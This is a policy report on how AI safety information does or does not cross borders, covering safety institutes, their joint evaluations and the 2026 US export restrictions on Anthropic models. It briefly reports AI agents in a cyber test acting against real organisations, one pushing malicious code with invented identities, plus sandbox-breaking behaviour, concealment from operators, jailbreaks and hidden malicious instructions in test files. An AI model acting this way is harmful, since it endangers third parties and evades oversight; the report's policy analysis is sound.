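# Fragmentation of international AI safety regimes along national lines

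## What safety information crosses borders, and what fragmentation means

Governments oversee the safety of advanced artificial intelligence mostly through national laws and agencies. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are in the United States and China, and their products are available nearly everywhere. Governments elsewhere therefore depend on foreign companies and agencies for much of what they know about the models their citizens use. Between 2023 and 2026, a number of governments set up bodies to test such models, wrote rules for checking them and began to collect reports of accidents. A government retrenches when it withdraws from shared arrangements of this sort or places national conditions on them. The worry is that a warning from one country will not reach another that needs it.

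The models in question are called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Definitions vary on where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Beijing-based group, also defines frontier models by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A strong model trained with less computing power than that could therefore count as frontier under the World Internet Conference's definition but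 fall outside California's law.

Developers test their own models, and so do two kinds of outsider. One is the AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and several more now meet in an international network. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and changed its name again in October 2026. The UK government says AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment and passes its findings to the developers. Testing by an outside body before the developer releases a model is called pre-release testing.

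The other kind is private. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI admitted Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in November 2026, and that their access can include source code, training data and saved copies of unfinished models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

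### Four kinds of safety information

Test results are the most familiar kind of safety information that crosses borders. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for its ability to attack computer systems. CAISI (2026) published the findings a week after the model's launch and shortly before Moonshot planned to release its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of attacks against the software engine inside the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. An agency that received only the scores could read too much into them, because the estimate of the model's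 overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and the simulated network had no defenders.

An audit report records an independent body's check of whether a developer meets stated safety requirements. METR (2026) did something close to this when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had concluded that its model posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. Readers abroad can learn from such a document how sound the developer's reasoning is, which they cannot learn from a benchmark score.

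Audits vary considerably in depth. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor sees and how much it must take on trust. They place the best current audits at the lowest level and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Readers of a foreign report therefore learn little from the word "audited" unless they know what the auditor had access to.

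An incident report notifies an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or acted without authorisation. AISI had to write one about its own testing after its staff discovered on 28 July 2026 that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had acted against real people and organisations on the internet during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI notified GitHub, the platform involved, and other affected parties, and published the report so that others could learn from it. The report also acknowledges that AISI made errors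 by leaving internet access open and not building monitoring to watch the test as it ran.

Methods are the last kind, and probably the easiest to share. AISI released Inspect, its software framework for testing language models, as open source in April 2024, so any other institute can run the same test in the same way. Consistency matters because AISI has found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes the capability that a test measures. Two institutes could test one model with the same questions and report different abilities because they had set different caps.

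### Four routes across a border

Safety information crosses borders most directly when a company shares it with a foreign government. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, let Britain's AISI test their models with some safety filters switched off. AISI calls these collaborations voluntary, so a company can decline. The company's home government can also block such sharing with an export control, a law that requires a licence before specified goods, software or technology may reach foreign persons.

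Public bodies also share information with one another. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research findings and access to models. AISI made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. Either government can let such an arrangement lapse, or keep it formally in place but share less. A developer may also be able to block sharing if it gave the first government access on the condition that the results not be passed on.

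A treaty or law can require whoever holds safety information to report it, rather than leaving the decision to them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives two precedents. The International Health Regulations require states to report signs of an outbreak within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents, so that nobody has to argue over definitions during a crisis. Legislators can end a reporting requirement by repealing the law, and governments can avoid one by leaving the treaty or never joining. A domestic reporting law also gets information only as far as the domestic regulator, unless something else permits or requires the regulator to share it.

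Finally, safety information can be published, which makes it available to governments that have no agreement with anyone, but also to attackers and competitors on the same day. Authors can always withhold their findings, and developers can often make them do so. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, some contracts between AI companies and their evaluators can bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

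Companies can obstruct nearly all of these routes without government help. So if less information crosses a border after a government reduces international cooperation, that alone does not prove the government stopped it.

### Fragmented rules and fragmented information

Fragmentation is the division of a field among separate authorities and rules that nobody designed to work together. In discussions of AI, the word covers both fragmented rules, where countries impose different duties, and fragmented information, where what one country's authorities learn does not reach the others. Either can occur without the other. Britain and the United States have no AI statute in common, yet their institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published one set of results. Conversely, two countries could have identical incident-reporting laws but not share the reports with each other.

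The rules are uneven. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one, across four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen address at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Most duties to report incidents rely on channels that older regimes built for other purposes, so reports of the same model failure could go to different kinds of offices in different countries.

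Even two binding regimes may not produce matching reports. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared California's law with the EU's AI Act and found that their harm categories differ. California's "critical safety incidents" have no direct European counterpart. An official merging the two sets of reports would first have to decide which entries describe the same sort of event.

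On information, the best count comes from the World Internet Conference, which rated the arrangements of 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. Fourteen had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, aligning standards and sharing evaluation protocols. Seven had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. It is tempting to read this as a story about borders, with governments happier to discuss methods than to hand over cases. The figure of six suggests a plainer explanation for at least part of it: most of these countries have no steady supply of incident reports to hand over. (The ratings would also miss any confidential channel, since they rest on public evidence.)

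Harmonisation and mutual recognition are common remedies for fragmented rules, but they affect the sharing of safety information differently. Under harmonisation, several jurisdictions adopt the same rules. Under mutual recognition, they agree to accept each other's tests, inspections or certificates while keeping their own rules. If two countries each require a cyber test before a model is released, harmonisation would give them one test and one pass mark. Mutual recognition would let a model certified by the first country's laboratory into the second, even though the two countries' tests differ. Harmonisation makes reports comparable but doesn't itself make countries share them. Mutual recognition requires each side to trust the other's inspectors, which usually takes some exchange of reports and methods, but the agreement may require only a certificate, which contains very little information.

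### What pooling is worth

An invented example shows what countries lose when each keeps its warnings to itself. The figures are illustrative and describe no real incidents. Five countries each see a particular warning sign once a year on average, say an agent concealing its actions from its operator. The sightings are independent, and the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that arrive at random at a constant average rate. A regulator recognises the pattern when it has three reports within the year. If λ is the average number of reports that reach the regulator in a year, and N the number that actually arrive, the chance of recognition is

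P(N ≥ 3) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

where the part after the minus sign is the chance of receiving no report, one or two.

A country working alone has λ = 1, so its chance of success is 1 − 2.5/e, or about 8%. If all five work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9197^5, about 34%, and a country that succeeds may not tell anyone. If all five send their reports to one database, λ = 5 and the chance is 1 − 18.5 × e^(−5), about 88%, even though no country has observed anything more than before.

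The example assumes that the reports are comparable, that countries report honestly and that disclosure has no drawbacks. Any of these assumptions may be wrong. If mismatched categories make half the reports unusable, λ falls to 2.5 and the chance of reaching three reports falls to about 46%. If two of the five countries conceal what they see, the chance is about 58%. Using a threshold of three also favours pooling, because harmless coincidences accumulate faster in a large database as well, and a sensible regulator might require more than three reports before raising an alarm.

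Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and other industries have acted on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the US aviation regulator. According to the report, a similar system for AI would narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and help both coordinate their fixes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the lessons of AI failures as "currently learned in isolation and shared inconsistently". Pooled reporting is meant to catch small warning signs, but Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

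### What sharing costs

The assumption of free disclosure is the weakest of the three. A detailed test result can reveal trade secrets, a security weakness such as an unrepaired way past a model's safeguards, or a dangerous capability that would help a hostile reader choose which model to steal or misuse. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, partly because they feared that evaluators working inside one company would carry its secrets to a rival. Both companies disputed parts of that account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential material but did not seek approval over full texts. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards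 as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk. Where the two overlap, no redaction rule can fully protect the company's secrets without withholding information the outsider needs.

A laboratory or government that discloses an incident also bears the embarrassment and the security risk, while most of those who learn from the disclosure are elsewhere. Mengesha describes much the same problem with developers' preparations for failure. Everyone gains a little when one company invests in them, but that company bears the whole expense, so companies invest too little.

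The usual compromise is to give some readers more information than others. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted versions, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. This works tolerably well within one country, but across borders it is unclear which countries' regulators should receive the full report. A foreign government with no legal claim or agreement of its own would get the same redacted version as the public.

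## The international network of AI safety institutes

In November 2024, ten governments connected their AI testing bodies in an international network, partly to stop national approaches from diverging. This was a partial step towards sharing more of their test results with one another than is made public. The network still meets, but its members have removed the word "safety" from its name and now write far more about how to test models than about sharing the results.

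### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The network grew out of a series of international AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the Atlantic Council, by the following spring Japan and Singapore had followed Britain and the United States in setting up safety institutes, and the EU had given its new AI Office a safety unit.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to bring such bodies together. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, lists steps they might take. These include sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", monitoring harms and safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building tests.

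The network began in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took no seats of their own, while Kenya joined without having signed. In its fact sheet on the launch, NIST, the American institute's parent agency for standards, listed avoiding a "patchwork of global governance" among the aims (2024).

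In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to share their most relevant research results and develop common practices for running and interpreting tests. The work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, again "as appropriate". Both texts qualify every promise of sharing like this, so a member can share nothing without breaking a commitment. The mission statement also leaves out safety incidents, which the Seoul signatories had proposed monitoring six months earlier. The members dropped that idea before the American administration changed and before the network removed "safety" from its name.

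### Three new names in 2025

France hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Britain declined to sign the closing statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI because it lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. The United States did not sign either.

The same week, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better suited its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government also told Parliament that it would share the institute's research "with our allies", in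 a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The mission statement had referred to sharing information with countries in all regions of the world.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. CIO Dive quoted him complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would stay within NIST. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it would also look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick's rhetoric was much harsher than Kyle's, but their lists of dangers overlap heavily.

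The network also changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is more openly national. It states that CAISI takes part to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

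### What the joint tests found

The members have run three joint tests, which are the best evidence of how they work together. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks. Their report (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) is more about the testing process than the model. The members used two of the benchmarks even though they knew these were probably too easy to separate good models from one another.

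Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. All three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The scores differed because the teams' software extracted the final answer differently and because they set different limits on the length of the model's answers. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

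Debugging could not close a gap between the teams' scores on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team got an F1 score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. F1 combines how many of the model's answers are correct with how many of the correct answers it finds. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two had kept theirs basic. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, the same model would need them under the American result but not under the other two.

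The second exercise, published for the Paris summit in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more downloadable models, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Members translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers from the members checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The AI grader disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then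 gave the harmful content.

Human reviewers also introduced national differences. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the request was harmless in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Two institutes could use the same software and prompts and still disagree about which answers are safe because their laws differ.

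In a separate strand on cyber-attacks, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on an internal benchmark that France provided (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The United States helped with the analysis. It had co-led the first exercise but is not listed among the participants in the third.

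That third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. Two AI graders disagreed with the human reviewers more often than the single grader had in the second exercise, by 15 to 36% for one and 23 to 41% for the other, depending on the language. In some of these cases, an agent started a malicious task, then stopped to ask for details. The humans failed it for going along with the request, while a grader passed it because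 the harm never happened.

Britain led the cyber strand, in which the British, Australian and EU bodies ran two models on Cybench and a second set of tasks. They started with common settings and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), made almost no difference. AISI has found elsewhere that token limits do change results, and it warned that a low limit could hold back more capable models.

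The published results of this strand are hard for an outsider to use because they identify the models only as "E" and "F", so a government cannot tell whether the findings apply to a model in use in its own country. The full report, by Seah and colleagues, found that Model E did worse when the testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, but that Model F did not. The summary in the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports the opposite. The full report is probably right, since it also attributes the difference to other settings that limited Model F's randomness.

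### What members actually exchange

Members have exchanged code, logs, transcripts, translated prompts, grading guides and at least one internal benchmark. Without this material, the three institutes would not have found out why their mathematics scores differed, but nearly all of it concerns method. In the first two exercises, the results came from models that any member could have downloaded and tested alone, yet Vij and colleagues still did not say which of the two had done worse.

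The national institutes hold more sensitive results. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings, and those results are presumably hard to share with the network's nine other members. Microsoft plans to use the network to share testing priorities and methods, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. That is much less than sharing findings about its models.

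Neither the two founding texts nor the later announcements require members to share unpublished results about a named model with each other, though members may do so privately, in pairs or as a whole group. The members' promises have changed over time.

| Document | Results on particular models | Safety incidents | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | May share information "as appropriate" | May monitor | May exchange tests or build them together |
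| Mission statement, November 2024 | May share domestic results "as appropriate" | Not mentioned | Plan common practices and shared interpretation |
| Renaming announcement, December 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Main purpose |
| Consensus statement, February 2026 | Evaluators should report results openly; how much to disclose is unsettled | Not mentioned | Eight points of agreement |
| Seoul meeting, July 2026 | Canadian paper favours openness with sensitive details withheld | Not mentioned | First best-practice document |

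The public account thus no longer mentions the promise to share domestic results, although nobody has formally withdrawn it. It instead discusses more broadly what any evaluator should publish. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from its write-up. It leaves open what evaluators should withhold to avoid helping others reproduce a dangerous capability. Canada's institute addressed that question for the Seoul meeting. It argued for as much transparency as possible but would withhold, for instance, test questions on biological weapons and ways past a model's safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

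The best-practice document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) addresses the problem that the first joint test exposed. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. To find the most that a model can do, they may need a different prompt for each model. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the difference between 82.7 and 73.3 unless the institutes first agree on the purpose of the test.

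The document covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of how models are inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person to do harm. It mostly leaves agents to other guides. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which the members named in 2024 as an area for joint work. The members may return to some of these subjects, and they have said they will pay particular attention to agents next. For now, the shared guidance does not cover the evidence that a government would most want when deciding whether a foreign model is dangerous.

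### Powers, money and absent countries

The network has no authority over its members, and most members have little over developers. AISI and CAISI both test unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Membership therefore gave Britain no right to the new models that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly withholding from it in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The EU's AI Office differs because it also enforces a binding AI law.

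Funding is also national, and the network's mission statement provides for no common budget or secretariat. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million, all for research on AI-generated content such as fake images and none for exchanging test results. That total includes one year of South Korea's pledge of $7.2 million over four years. It also includes $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

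China has never been a member, although it took part in the Bletchley summit. CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence makes an invitation to China unlikely. Members can still test Chinese models whose weights are public, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but such tests don't give them information about unreleased Chinese models or incidents inside Chinese companies. India is not a member either, and Kenya is the only African member. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data listed the launch of a separate Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation as part of the programme of the Indian summit in February 2026.

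### Did the members retreat from safety?

Some observers see the new names as a retreat. Carvao (2025) describes the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw Britain moving away from safety towards national security. Others think the institutes are doing much the same work under names that more governments can accept. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, said it had focused on security from the start. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the American centre as continuing its core mission under a new name.

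Both sides are partly right about the national institutes. Britain did rule out work on bias, so people who count discrimination among AI's safety risks have lost a public body to test for it. But neither institute stopped looking for dangerous capabilities, and CAISI renegotiated and expanded its access to unreleased models in 2026. Names are a poor guide to what these bodies do. NIST's industry consortium dropped "safety" from its title in 2026 but still has groups on risks, bias, and chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

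The idea that the network narrowed its focus to technical work fits the dates better. In their first joint test, a year before the name change, the members were already studying methods rather than models, and they had already left incidents out of the mission statement. The narrower agenda has also lasted. All ten members remained in July 2026, after the presidency had changed hands in both the United States and South Korea, and the best-practice document builds on draft guidance from NIST, which gives the American government a stake in it. It is impossible to know whether the United States would have left a network that kept its old name and pressed for test results, but its reduced role in the 2025 joint tests and its stated terms for taking part suggest that it might have.

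The members achieved this durability by limiting what the network covers. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the network one of the most tangible innovations to come out of the summits. That seems fair for its work on methods, but a member that wants to know what another has found in an unreleased model still has to ask that government or the developer, and either can refuse.

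## US limits on foreign access to frontier models in 2026

The American government restricted foreign access to new frontier models twice in 2026, and both restrictions ended within weeks. In June a Commerce Department order required licences for two Anthropic models, and Britain's AISI lost access to both. In September AISI did not get access to another Anthropic model, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The September restriction apparently relied on that request alone, without a legal order.

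### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order setting out how developers may show new models to the American government before anyone else. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

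The order does not mention allied governments or foreign testers. A body like AISI could gain access only as one of the other trusted partners, after the Americans. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the arrangement a "preview of the preview" and objects mainly to its secrecy, because outsiders cannot see the threshold or the criteria.

### The letter of 12 June

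Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the order. Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, but it has stronger safeguards against misuse, so anyone could use it. The American government and AISI both helped test those safeguards before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. Bloomberg later published the text.

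The US government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the directive to suspend access to Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it. According to Anthropic, the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, and the government had provided only verbal evidence.

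The letter raised the fear that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). A ban on all foreigners goes well beyond that fear. The British government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain was probably not the target, though. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that officials wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them, and Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also rejects the idea of a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. AISI still lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic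 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Is a prompt from abroad an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security explains.

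Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

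Treating remote use of a model as an export was also new. The export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A copy of a model's weights would fit these rules fairly well, but Fable's users send prompts to a server and get answers back without receiving the weights.

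The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

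The government could answer that access to a model can give away some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the distillation argument weak because the same regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the rules don't treat handing over object code as releasing the source.

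Rozenshtein looks instead at the model's answers, which might count as technology if they contain information needed for a controlled hacking tool. That would support a control on dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

If using a model from abroad is an export, so is evaluating it from abroad, and Commerce could require foreign testers such as AISI to get a licence for each model they want to test.

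### The exemption, the lawsuit and the withdrawal

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the letter. Legion built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. Anthropic did not join the case.

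Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a second letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Access to Mythos 5 now depended more on the employer's country than on the user's, so a British engineer could use it at one of those companies but not at AISI. Fable stayed under the original requirement.

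Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that a licence "is no longer required" for either model. Fable returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. The order of 2 June had left this early access voluntary. Anthropic would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

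The withdrawal also left the court with little to strike down. No judge appears to have decided whether remote access to a model is an export. In the letter, as quoted, Lutnick ended the requirement but did not give up the claim that Commerce could impose one.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request to test first

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing beforehand, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic gave no reason for withholding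 the model.

AISI still had some access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson who said the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, ahead of its public release only the week before.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official explained the request to Politico and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, both anonymously. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.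 Kelly took the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on 22 September. When the article appeared, neither company had confirmed that the request covered these models.

The request may explain the refusal of Mythos 5.1, but the public evidence is inconclusive. The official called the practice "our policy with every new frontier model", and Anthropic announced that it was coordinating with the government to expand access to international partners. However, the date of the request is not public, and GPT-6 Astra reached AISI at about the same time. A policy covering every new model should have blocked that access too, unless American agencies had already finished with the model.

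The two models also differed in ways that could explain their different treatment. OpenAI was about to offer Astra to the public, while Anthropic had relaxed Mythos 5.1's safeguards and kept it within a closed group. Anthropic may have limited that group to Americans because of its June understanding with the government, or out of its own caution. The government probably had some influence on that decision, but nobody has shown that this particular request caused it.

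### American systems first

The official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners. This reason has merit, because a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and whoever has it first gets a head start. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, the next version, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test.

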